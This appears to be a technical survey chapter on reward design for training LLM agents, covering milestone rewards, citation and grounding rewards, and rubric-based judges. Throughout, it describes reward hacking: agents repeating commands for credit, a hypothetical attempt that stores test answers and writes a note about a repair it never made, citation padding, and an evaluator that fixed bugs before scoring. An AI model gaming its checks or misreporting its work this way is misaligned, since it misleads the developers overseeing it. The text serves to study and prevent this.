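Lean or an ordinary program can check some postconditions, such as whether a file exists. Others need a judge, and an agent can exploit those that do. For example, if a condition asks for repeated attempts to fix and retest the program, the agent can rerun the same test command several times. The system therefore lowers the reward to −1 or less for steps that simple rules flag as empty activity, such as a third identical command in a row, a command that only waits, or one that prints a fixed text. Following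 these rules earns nothing extra, so an agent can't exploit them to gain reward.

After 30 updates, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 56.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when trained with these penalties and 49.4% when trained without them. Without the penalties, the model repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training. This is direct evidence that agents exploit stage rewards when they can easily meet the conditions through repetition.

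In another comparison of the same length, the model trained on outcomes alone improved for about 15 updates and then fell back to roughly its starting level, while the full system improved throughout. This favours the full system, but only weakly, because the baseline collapsed. The full system also includes the planning phase, which by itself raised the untrained model's score from 42.4% to 44.0%.

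Language models write the conditions, divide the attempt into stages and judge conditions that a program cannot check, and Lean's formal checks cannot guarantee that they do so correctly. In an audit of 1,200 attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 found errors in 8.0% of the annotated conditions, 6.2% of the assignments to stages and 4.8% of the stage rewards. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 180 of its verdicts and found one mistake.

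### Which milestones are safe to reward

A milestone is safest to reward if every successful attempt must reach it, the agent cannot easily fake it, and the agent receives the reward only once. The table applies these conditions to possible milestones in the date-parsing task.

| Milestone | Necessary for success? | Hard to fake? | Can pay only once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser runs without an error | Yes | No, the original parser already does | Yes |
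| The agent reruns the tests after an edit | No | No | No, unless the designer caps it |
| The agent's script fails on the original code and passes on the official repair | No | Mostly | Yes |
| The parser correctly reads fresh, random dates in the format it used to misread | Yes | Yes, stored answers would not cover them | Yes |

Rewarding the reproduction script would disadvantage an agent that found the bug by reading the code and fixed it directly. The random dates avoid this problem, and they are the only milestone in the table that separates A from C. They would work just as well as a final test.

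The size of the bonus also affects which option the agent should choose. In the earlier choice between an incomplete patch and a riskier full rewrite, a one-time bonus of 0.1 per newly passing test favoured the patch, even though every test is necessary for success. With a bonus of 0.05, the patch yields 0.30 and the rewrite 0.405 on average, so the agent should again choose the rewrite. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem for a bonus of any size if its conditions hold.

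When every attempt fails, even a small bonus can have a large effect under GRPO, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies the bonus. A milestone that the agent can fake is therefore most dangerous on tasks the policy cannot yet solve, where developers also have the most reason to add milestones.

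## Checking answers against retrieved sources

The ten tests don't check the note, so attempt C loses nothing for its three unsupported claims. A grounding reward addresses this by giving credit for claims that the retrieved sources support. It matters most for agents that produce only text, such as those that search the web to answer a question.

### How a search agent can be right by luck

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical search agent. Its search tool returns the titles, URLs and short extracts of matching pages. A second tool shows the beginning of a page, and a third finds a keyword in it. The agent's final response contains an explanation with citations and a short answer. A judge compares the short answer with a stored answer.

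Suppose an agent is asked for the birthplace of the engineer who designed a certain bridge that opened in 1932. The agent should identify the bridge, then the engineer, then the city. But it could instead think of a famous bridge engineer and look up his birthplace without ever checking the bridge. If the guess is right, the outcome reward is still 1.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a question agents had checked when they answered it correctly. They used questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and kept only those that all the agents had solved. These questions contained an average of 10.1 conditions that the answer had to meet. The agent trained on outcomes alone cited evidence linked to its answer for only 4.0 of them, compared with 4.5 before reinforcement learning. The count covers only the agent's final response, so the agent may have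 checked more conditions than it reported.

### Scoring a note claim by claim

A basic grounding reward takes four steps:

1. Split the note into separate factual claims.
2. Find the passage that the agent cited for each claim.
3. Have a judge decide whether the passage supports the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into one number.

The simplest number is precision:

precision = supported claims in the note / all claims in the note

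Attempts A to D score 1, 1, 0.4 and 1. This catches C, but D gets full marks for a single supported claim, the same as A gets for explaining the whole repair. A second measure, recall, corrects this:

recall = required claims that the note makes and supports / all required claims

Suppose a complete note needs four claims. Notes A and B each make all four, note C makes two, and note D makes one. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only if both are high.

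| Attempt | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean | Advantage from precision | Advantage from harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | −1.73 | −0.92 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | +0.58 | −1.08 |

B still ties with A, because the documentation cannot reveal that B's parser misses a case.

Measuring recall requires a list of the claims a report should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) derives this list from documents before the task is written, whereas the usual approach is to start with a task and then guess what a good report should contain. A language model divides a broad topic into narrower and narrower questions, retrieves passages for each, and drops questions that the passages cannot answer. From the resulting tree, it writes a research task together with the criteria for scoring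 it. If the model follows the tree, the task never requires a fact that is missing from the document collection.

To compare the two approaches, Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names and dates, with plausible wrong ones. The original report scored higher than the altered one in 93.9% of pairs under criteria from the tree, and in 86.8% under criteria written from the task with the help of a search. The agent trained with the tree's criteria averaged 67.1 on three research benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for the agent trained with the other criteria.

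DeepRubric has a separate citation reward, which uses the terms precision and recall differently. Its **citation recall** is 1 if the cited passages fully support a claim, 0.5 if they partially support it and 0 if they don't support it. A factual claim without a citation gets 0, while a sentence that needs no citation, such as a transition, gets 1. Its **citation precision** is 1 if the cited passages contain key information for the claim and 0 if they are irrelevant. A sentence without a citation gets a precision of 1. DeepRubric takes the harmonic mean of the two scores for each claim, then averages over the claims.

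Neither measure detects omissions. D's only claim has a supporting citation and its question doesn't need one, so D's average is 1. That average makes up 60% of the citation reward, and the rest depends on format, including whether the citations point to real passages and whether there are at least six different ones. D would still earn about 0.9 with its one citation. C could raise its average from 0.4 to 0.7 by adding five sentences that make no factual claim. DeepRubric relies on its scored criteria, which have a larger weight in the total reward, to penalize such reports for omissions.

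During reinforcement learning, DeepRubric's agent improved from 83.9 to 91.5 in citation precision and from 61.4 to 72.2 in citation recall on a science benchmark. The agent learned from all parts of the reward at once, so these gains do not show how much the citation reward contributed.

### Relevant, supported, true and used

A citation can fail in four different ways, and a judge that compares a claim with a passage can detect only two of them.

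| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The passage is about the subject of the claim | A claim about leap years cites the installation guide |
| Supported | The passage contains the information in the claim | The page discusses leap years but not the rule in the claim |
| True | The claim is correct | The page gives an outdated rule |
| Used | The agent relied on the passage | The agent guessed the rule and added the citation afterwards |

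Suppose a date parser's documentation says the parser reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April, but a later release changed this to 4 March and nobody updated the page. If an agent's note repeats the documentation, its claim is relevant and supported but false. A grounding reward would give that note full credit and penalize one that cited the same page but gave the correct behaviour. Running the parser would show which date is correct, but many questions have no such test.

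It is harder to establish whether the agent used a passage. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between using sources and citing them. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 256 questions from supplied documents. In 74 cases the model's reasoning included a plan to cite, but only eight of those answers contained a citation. A reward based on citations would treat the other 66 as ungrounded, even where the model had drawn on the documents.

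The judge doesn't detect the opposite case, in which the agent guesses a claim and then adds a citation that supports it. A developer could test for this by removing or altering the cited passage, running the agent again and checking whether the claim changes. Neither DeepRubric's citation reward nor Zhang and colleagues' method includes such a test, which would add computation to every attempt.

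### Following the evidence to the answer

Zhang and colleagues proposed citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) in January 2026 to make guessing less profitable. Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple statements with blanks for the things the agent has to find. The bridge question becomes "bridge X opened in 1932", "engineer Y designed bridge X" and "engineer Y was born in city Z". After each attempt, the method checks the final response in three steps:

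1. A judge looks for the name that the response gives for each blank. A statement counts only if the response fills all of its blanks.
2. The judge decides whether the pages cited in the response support each completed statement.
3. A program checks whether each supported statement connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements that share a name with it.

The reward is the share of statements that pass all three steps. Suppose the agent gives the right engineer and city but names the wrong bridge, which also opened in 1932. The sources support the opening date and the birthplace, but not the statement that connects them, because the engineer did not design that bridge. The opening date is therefore not connected to the answer, and the reward is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

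The method does not store the correct names of the bridge and the engineer, so a consistent chain of evidence could lead to a wrong city and still score well. Zhang and colleagues therefore add CaRR only to attempts with a correct final answer.

The model has 30 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,200 questions, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt. The table gives its average accuracy on four search benchmarks, including tests with twice that limit.

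| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Outcome reward only | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Outcome reward and CaRR | 38.2% | 43.0% |

With the longer limit, outcome-only training gave no improvement. The agent had learned to stop early, making fewer tool calls as training went on, and it tended to settle on an answer that fitted the last few conditions of a question. With CaRR, the number of tool calls fell at first and then kept rising, and the agent made good use of the longer limit.

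Without the connection check, a smaller model's average at the longer limit was 31.9% instead of 36.6%, because the agent learned to cite facts that satisfied individual statements but were unrelated to its answer.

CaRR depends heavily on its judge. In a manual review of ten attempts, the judge was right on 97.7% of the names and 95.1% of the supported statements. Those attempts came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the review does not show how well the judge evaluates output from a policy trained on its verdicts. CaRR also needs questions that list their own conditions, which requests for a report on a broad topic rarely do.

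### Several pages with one origin

A claim with three citations may rest on a single source, because all three pages may have copied the same press release. Zhao and colleagues grade answers with a series of checks, which include whether the cited sources are independent and how the answer handles disagreement between sources. The grade is the number of the first check that the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. They graded 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All of them had already passed an automatic correctness check.

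| Grade | First failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid, relevant citation for the main claim | 9.0% |
| 2 | Only one cited source supports it | 1.6% |
| 3 | The supporting sources have a single origin | 33.2% |
| 4 | The sources conflict and the answer overlooks it | 12.5% |
| 5 | The answer overstates what the sources agree on, or does not say which source holds which view | 9.8% |
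| 6 | The answer weighs the sources badly, for example by preferring an outdated one | 0.8% |
| 7 | None | 33.2% |

A third of these correct answers relied on sources that only appeared to confirm each other. The figures come from one service and mostly Chinese text, so other agents may do better or worse.

To use the grades as a reward, Zhao and colleagues needed a judge that used little compute. Ordinary answers rarely reach the last checks, so the team built training examples by rewriting real answers and adding documents to the retrieved set. A judge with 4 billion parameters, trained on these examples, correctly graded 83.9% of the 1,160 answers in a benchmark. The best general-purpose model they tested reached 86.6% but generated 6.4 times as many tokens.

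The team then trained Qwen3-8B with this judge's grade, converted to a number from 0 to 1, as its only reward. The retrieved documents were fixed, so the model could improve only by writing a better answer from them. Its average grade from a different judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers graded 5 or more rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right, and the experiment does not show that correctness improved or even stayed the same.

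The agent could achieve part of such a gain by presenting copies as independent sources. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the grades on questions where all the support in the retrieved documents comes from one original source. An honest answer to such a question deserves at most a 3, so a higher grade indicates that the judge made a mistake or the agent tricked it.

The grades also depend on more than one independent source being available. All of A's claims rest on the library's own documentation, so A would get at most a 3, a reward of 1/3, even though that documentation is the natural authority on how the library should behave. For such a task, a designer would have to drop the requirement for independent sources.

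### Rewards for finding evidence and for answering

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can learn from evidence alone. It used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. HotpotQA's creators marked the supporting facts for each question, so a program can reward an agent for finding them. The table shows the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

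| Reward used in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 46.78% |
| Evidence only | 47.27% |
| Correct answer only | 57.73% |
| Both | 61.40% |

Rewarding evidence alone had almost no effect, even with perfect annotations. An agent can find the right passages and still draw the wrong conclusion, which this reward did not correct. The evidence reward added 3.67 points when combined with the outcome reward. One likely reason is that it still distinguishes between attempts when all attempts in a group are correct or all are wrong, in which case the outcome reward gives no signal.

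Most questions have no annotated evidence, so Xu and colleagues also built a verifier that uses fixed rules, such as checking that a quoted passage appears in the source. Adding it to the outcome reward gave an accuracy of 60.18% and kept about two thirds of the gain. Using a language model to judge the evidence gave 58.28%. The differences are only a few points, and they come from one small model. The experiment measured only whether answers were correct, so it does not show whether the better-trained agents also supported their answers better.

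Like CaRR, Xu and colleagues' verifier checks the evidence once the attempt is over. But CaRR gives the whole response one score, whereas Xu and colleagues assign each piece of evidence to the step that produced it:

rₜ = (1 − w) × evidence reward at step t, plus w × outcome reward if t is the last step

where w is between 0 and 1. A useful search can then earn credit in an attempt that ends with a wrong answer. In the date-parsing task, an agent could earn this credit by opening the right page of the documentation, but the reward could not take into account whether the note later misquoted that page. Rewards for individual searches are also easy to collect if they ignore what the search found. DeepRubric gives a small reward for tool calls that reaches its maximum at six, so an agent that needs only two has a reason to make four more.

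### Rewarding answers without contradictions

A grounding reward can also work for a model that does not search. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had models answer from memory and used retrieval only to compute the reward. They collected up to ten web pages for each training question in advance. After the model answers, a program picks the eight most relevant extracts, and a judge checks the whole answer for contradictions with them. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 0 if the judge finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

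This standard is more lenient than requiring support. C would lose the reward for its three unsupported claims only if the documentation contradicted at least one of them. If the documentation did not mention them, C would earn 1, like A, B and D. C would also earn 1 if the search returned only irrelevant pages, because they could not contradict its claims.

Even so, the reward cut the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. The model mostly left out false claims rather than replacing them with correct ones. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

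### Padding, easy claims and silence

An agent rewarded for backing its claims with sources has an incentive to cite too many. In CaRR, the judge reads all the cited pages together, so each extra citation raises the chance that a page happens to support a claim. Zhang and colleagues therefore count at most 20 URLs per response. This limits unnecessary citations but still leaves room for them, since their agents cited only about four pages on average.

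Easy claims are a bigger problem for rewards based on the share of supported claims. If eight of ten claims in an answer are true, adding ten trivial truths raises the share from 80% to 90%. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with VeriScore, a measure of this kind, its answers drifted towards general statements that nobody could dispute and true but irrelevant facts. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge rates the quality of answers to everyday requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward it fell only to 53.9, because trivial truths cannot make up for a false claim.

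When Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward, with 1 for any score above one half, answer quality still suffered. They conclude that a yes-or-no reward is not enough by itself and that the judge also has to assess the answer as a whole.

The binary reward instead encourages the model to say less. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with thirty passes 21% of the time. An empty answer always passes. The main protection is the penalty for drifting from the original model. In one test, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers with a penalty weight of 0.001, and a weight of 0.003 prevented this. But 0.001 worked well in the main run with Qwen3-8B, so developers have to find the right weight by trial and error.

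Declining to answer can also be the right behaviour. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that Qwen3-8B usually gets wrong, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess anyway, the model did as well as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

The reward is the same for "I don't know" as for a correct answer, so the model has no reason to answer when it could decline. A designer who can tell declining from answering correctly could give 1 for a correct answer, 0.3 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model would then get a higher reward on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 30%.

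## Rubrics scored by a language model

A grounding reward checks whether sources support the claims in a note, but not whether a reader could follow the note's explanation of the repair. No test can check that either. To score qualities like this, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a judge decide how well an attempt meets each one.

### From criteria to a number

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

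reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here sₖ is the judge's score for criterion k, and wₖ is its weight. In the simplest rubrics, the judge answers yes (1) or no (0) to each criterion. Suppose a judge reads the four notes from the date-parsing task and applies five criteria, each weighted 0.2.

| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note identifies the cause of the bug | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
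| The note explains how the repair works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The note cites the documentation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The note describes how the agent checked the repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The note has headings and a worked example | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **Advantage** | +0.33 | +0.33 | +1.00 | −1.67 |

The judge places C first because C's note is the most polished. It has no access to the program, so it can't detect that C's note explains a repair the agent never made, or distinguish A's complete repair from B's incomplete one.

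A designer can give a criterion a negative weight, so that meeting it lowers the reward. Suppose the judge also reads the program, and the designer adds a sixth criterion, "the program stores answers for particular dates", with a weight of −0.5. C's reward then falls to 0.5 and its advantage to −0.30, while the advantages of A and B rise to +0.90. With a weight of only −0.2, C would still tie with A and B.

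The size of the weight matters more than its sign. The designer could instead award 0.5 to every program without stored answers. This would add 0.5 to A, B and D and nothing to C. The gaps between the attempts would stay the same, so GRPO would compute the same advantages. The sign makes a difference only if the designer also uses the total in another way, such as raising negative totals to zero or keeping only attempts above a fixed score.

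A criterion can also be scored on a scale with a description of each level. This is a compromise between yes-or-no checklists and written critiques. According to Shan and Shao, checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while critiques express more but are hard to turn into a number. On a scale from 0 to 10, B's parser might get 8 for "reads every date format", where a yes-or-no judge would have to give it 0. But the judge then has to distinguish a 7 from an 8 consistently.

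### Who writes the criteria

Some developers apply one fixed set of principles, often called a constitution, to every task, and others use a separate rubric for each task. Shan and Shao compare a constitution to a prior in probability, a general expectation about which qualities matter before seeing the task. They describe a task's own rubric as that expectation adjusted to the task.

Experts know which mistakes matter in their field, but they can't write a rubric for each of several hundred thousand training tasks. They can write one for each type of task, such as "repair a bug and explain it", though that rubric won't cover the details of a particular bug.

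A language model can write a separate rubric for each task. Given only the task description, it tends to write only criteria that suit almost any note, like the five in the table. If it also has a reference answer, such as the official repair, it can require the note to mention the date format that the original parser misread. Like tests based on a merged change, such criteria can require details that other good solutions lack. A model can also derive criteria from the differences between better and worse answers.

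A model that writes the rubric twice may produce two different rubrics. Shan and Shao therefore give a more general formula, in which the reward is the average over the rubrics the model might write. If the model writes five rubrics for the date-parsing task and only one of them mentions headings, C's layout has a fifth of the influence it would have if that rubric were the only one. Judging then takes about five times as much computation.

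### What the judge can see

A good criterion is useless if the judge lacks the evidence to apply it. The table shows what different kinds of evidence could reveal about attempt C.

| What the judge examines | What it could discover about C |
|---|---|
| The note | A clear, well-organized explanation |
| The note and the program | The stored answers |
| The whole trajectory | The search through the repository's history for the expected outputs |
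| The running program | Wrong results for dates that are not in the tests |

Giving the judge more evidence also takes more computation and creates more chances for it to miss something. The stored answers may be a few lines in a long file, and the command that searched for them may be one of hundreds.

The choice of evidence is especially important for web pages, which have to look right as well as work. *The Verification Horizon* describes a static judge that reads a page's code and looks at screenshots. Its rubrics contain an average of 25.9 criteria. About 38% of these concern functions, such as whether a button works, and 19% concern content. The rest cover appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10 and is instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt.

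The rubrics also helped human reviewers agree with each other more often, partly by making them less inclined to prefer a page that looked impressive but didn't work.

### Good at ranking models, poor at single comparisons

The Qwen team tested the static judge on 671 web development tasks and eight models. It compared the results with human judgments on the overall ranking of the eight models and on single pairs of results, which the team calls battles. The default and strict instructions differ mainly in how demanding they tell the judge to be.

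| Judge model | Instructions | Agreement on the ranking (Kendall's τ) | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.714 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.714 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.786 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.786 | 36.1% |

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Eight models form 28 pairs, so these values mean that the judges put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs in the same order as people did. The two judge models disagreed with each other on at most one pair. The ranking is therefore reproducible, but it could still be wrong, because two models from the same developer may share preferences.

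Agreement on single comparisons was much lower, at 34% to 41%. Random guessing between two outcomes would match people half the time, so the low rate suggests that the comparisons allowed ties as a third outcome. If so, random guessing would match people about a third of the time, and the judges did only slightly better.

Both results can be true because errors cancel in a large average. Suppose one model produces the better page on every task, and a judge recognizes the better page only 55% of the time. Over 671 tasks, the judge would still have a more than 99% chance of ranking the better model first overall.

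Training can't rely on this average. Under GRPO, the judge's errors in comparing attempts at one task go directly into the advantages. With two attempts and the same judge, which is right 55% of the time, the update would reinforce the worse page 45% of the time. These attempts also come from a single model, so they are probably more alike and harder to tell apart than pages from eight different models.

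Training averages over many updates, so the judge's random errors mainly slow it down. Consistent errors are worse. If the judge regularly prefers longer code, for example, every update pushes the policy toward longer code. A developer who wants to use a judge as a reward should therefore measure how well it compares attempts at the same task. Ranking models well is weak evidence that a judge can do this. In the Qwen study, the judge that ranked models slightly better did worse on single comparisons.

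The strict instructions lowered the scores and spread them further apart without changing the ranking. This has little effect on GRPO's advantages, but it would matter to a developer who keeps only the attempts that score above a fixed threshold.

### A judge that uses the page

A screenshot shows a page in only one state. It does not show what a menu contains before someone opens it, or whether a form rejects an invalid address. The code offers some clues, but the judge has to guess how it will behave. The Qwen team therefore built an interactive judge, which works in three stages:

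1. A planning model receives the rubric and a description of the page, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling.
2. A program carries out these actions in a real browser and records the screen and any changes to the page.
3. The judge scores the page against the rubric, using frames from the recording and the source code.

The planner writes the whole list in advance because an agent that chose each action after seeing the last result would need more computation, and its early mistakes could lead to later ones. But the plan can't adapt. If the first click opens an unexpected window, the remaining actions may miss their targets, and a page could lose points for functions that the judge never reached.

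The team trained a model with the interactive judge and with two static judges. With the static judges, the model raised its scores by writing longer and longer styling code and scripts. With the interactive judge, the code's length stayed stable and the model did better on the test tasks. The team attributes this to the interactive judge rewarding behaviour instead of source code. That can only be part of the explanation, because this judge reads the source code too. Extra code probably raises the score less when a recording shows that it does nothing.

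*The Verification Horizon* also reports a simpler use of the interactive judge. A model made four attempts at each task, the judge selected among them, and the team trained the model to imitate the selected attempts. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The human evaluation is the better evidence because it does not depend on an automated judge. But the team does not report a version trained on randomly selected attempts, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

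The team also measured how much the interactive judge varies by having it score the same recordings of 300 tasks five times and computing a chess-style rating each time. The ratings spanned 22.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 26.1 points for a Qwen model in training. The gap between the two models was about 40 points, so the ratings are precise enough to tell them apart. But training uses the score for a single attempt, which must be less stable than a rating based on 300 tasks.

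### An evaluator for whole repositories

A rubric is harder to apply when the agent has to build an entire software project from a written specification. The specification leaves most of the design open, so tests written in advance may not fit the result. For these tasks, the Qwen team uses another agent as the judge. The judge turns the specification into a checklist, explores the repository and runs its own tests. It then reports the share of checklist items that pass and an overall score weighted by the importance of each item.

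To evaluate this agent, the team took 104 specifications for which a real project with tests already existed. Other models built up to four repositories from each specification, and the team used the project's own tests as the standard. The team then improved the evaluator's instructions in several rounds, each time addressing a mistake they had noticed. In the table, the third column shows how often the evaluator gave its highest score to the repository that did best on the tests. The fourth gives Kendall's τ for the repositories within each task. The last gives the average loss in test score from choosing the repository the evaluator scored highest instead of the best one.

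| Version | Main change to the instructions | Best repository chosen | τ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write and run tests instead of only reading the code | 57.9% | 0.379 | 0.086 |
| 2 | Check that the whole program works from start to finish | 63.9% | 0.420 | 0.088 |
| 3 | Don't repair the code, rely on its existing tests or excuse its failures | 62.4% | 0.440 | 0.081 |
| 4 | Read only the parts of the code needed for the evaluation | 67.4% | 0.473 | 0.089 |
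| 5 | Follow long lists of forbidden commands and extra procedures | 59.6% | 0.471 | 0.098 |

A judge with tools can alter the work it is scoring. In the third round, the evaluator sometimes fixed bugs in the repository before scoring it, which hid the defects it was supposed to find.

The team concludes that moderately detailed instructions help, but too many rules overwhelm the evaluator. The improvement up to the fourth version is fairly clear in the first two measures, though the average loss hardly changed. The decline in the fifth version is less certain, because it amounts to about eight of the 104 tasks and τ stayed almost the same. In another comparison, what appears to be the same model with the fourth set of instructions chose the best repository only 62.6% of the time, so a difference of five points can arise without any change to the instructions.

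The results are also mixed on how to compute the final number. The team prefers the overall score to the share of passed items because it found that the overall score matches the tests more closely, but this holds only for versions 4 and 5. Under the first three versions, the share matched the tests better, and its correlation of 0.62 under version 2 is the highest in that series. An overall score can correct for bad weights, but only if the judge has a good sense of what matters.

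How good an evaluator has to be depends on its purpose. With the fourth set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the best repository 70.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. But when the team used them as filters and kept every repository with a score of 8 or more, the average test scores were nearly the same, at 0.615 and 0.611. A filter only has to keep out bad work, while reinforcement learning also needs the attempts at each task to be ranked correctly, with scores that differ enough to produce a signal.

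The team has so far reported training results only for filtering. A small model trained to imitate 9,139 attempts that the evaluator approved scored 23.5, while one trained on the same number of randomly chosen attempts scored 21.6. A model trained for longer on all 19,050 unfiltered attempts scored 24.8. Filtering therefore selected better examples than random choice did, but having twice as many examples helped at least as much.

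### Criteria for how the agent works

Unlike the rubrics above, which score the result, a process rubric scores how the agent worked. Peng and colleagues use one to reward agents for checking their own repairs, which final tests don't measure. Their judge reads the whole attempt, with long tool outputs shortened, and scores it from 0 to 1 on each of seven dimensions. One dimension covers the repair. The other six, which make up 85% of the total weight, cover the agent's checks, such as whether it wrote a test that reproduces the bug and whether it took failures seriously.

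The judge sees the official repair and the names of the official tests, which help it decide whether the agent's tests were relevant. Under its instructions, it must not penalize an agent for writing a different repair or for not running the hidden tests. It also must not lower a score just because an error message appears, since errors are a normal part of exploring a program. An agent loses points for responding badly to an error, for example by ignoring a failed test and submitting its work anyway.

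With these weights, a perfect repair that the agent never checked scores 0.15, while a faulty repair with excellent checks could score up to 0.85. B could therefore score higher than A if it tested its incomplete repair more thoroughly, so the process score makes sense only as an addition to the final tests, which is how Peng and colleagues present it. It is mainly useful when all attempts fail the tests, because it can still distinguish between them.

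The model solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified before either kind of training, 69.1% after training on test results with balanced groups, and 69.7% after training with the process rubric. The difference between the two methods is three of 500 tasks, which is too small to show that the rubric helped the model solve more tasks.

Peng and colleagues also conclude that the agent's habits improved, because the judge's average score rose to 0.76 during training. But the agent was trained to raise that score, so people or a different judge would have to review the attempts to confirm that its checks became more useful and not just more visible.

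This rubric assesses the process but produces one score for the whole attempt. A judge can also apply criteria to single steps. According to Shan and Shao, such methods divide the record into steps, score each one and pass the scores to the training algorithm. These methods depend on a sensible division into steps. In attempt B, the agent's diagnosis could earn credit on its own only if it and the flawed edit were separate steps.

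### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric can stop being useful as the policy improves. In the example, all four notes cite the documentation, so the third criterion has no effect on the advantages.

Some developers therefore revise the rubric during training. Shan and Shao list DR Tulu, a research agent trained with GRPO, among the systems with evolving criteria. They also describe EvoLM, which forms pairs of better and worse answers from the policy's own output and prefers rubrics that lead a fixed judge to score the better answer well above the worse one. The first rubric for the date-parsing task would do badly on the pair A and C, because it scores the worse attempt 0.2 higher. EvoLM still needs a reliable way to decide which answer is better.

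Suppose the designer replaces the third criterion with "the documentation supports every claim in the note". A, B and D meet the new criterion, but C does not. Although C's note is unchanged, its reward falls from 1.0 to 0.8, tying it with A and B.

If the rubric changes during training, rewards from different stages are no longer comparable. The average reward may stay level while the work gets better if the criteria become stricter as the policy improves, or rise without any improvement if they become easier to meet. The change doesn't affect individual GRPO updates as long as the judge applies the same rubric to every attempt in a group. PPO is more sensitive because its value model learned to predict rewards under the old rubric.

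A developer can restore a common standard by keeping one rubric fixed and using it only to measure progress, or by having the judge rescore a sample of old attempts after each revision. This also helps detect what Shan and Shao call criterion drift, in which the policy's output shapes the rubric, the rubric shapes the policy, and the two can move together towards something nobody intended.

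## How training exploits rubrics and judges

A fixed rubric can also misdirect training in two ways. In a judge error, the judge gives credit for a criterion that the attempt did not meet. For example, Attempt D's note only asks a question, but a careless judge might accept it as a statement of the bug's cause. In a rubric omission, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters. In the date-parsing task, C ranked highest under the first rubric partly because no criterion mentioned stored answers. A more accurate judge would correct the judge error but not the omission.

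### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which the data company Scale AI published in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject they ran the training twice and changed only the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on the training.

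Before training, the team compared the two judges with the panel's majority verdict on single criteria.

| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with the panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
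| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These percentages are shares of all verdicts. The false positive rate is higher because it is a share of only the unmet criteria. If the science answers missed 60% of their criteria, for instance, the weak judge would have accepted a third of those as met.

To follow what the policy learns, the team defined an exploitation rate. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it 25 updates earlier. Then

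exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

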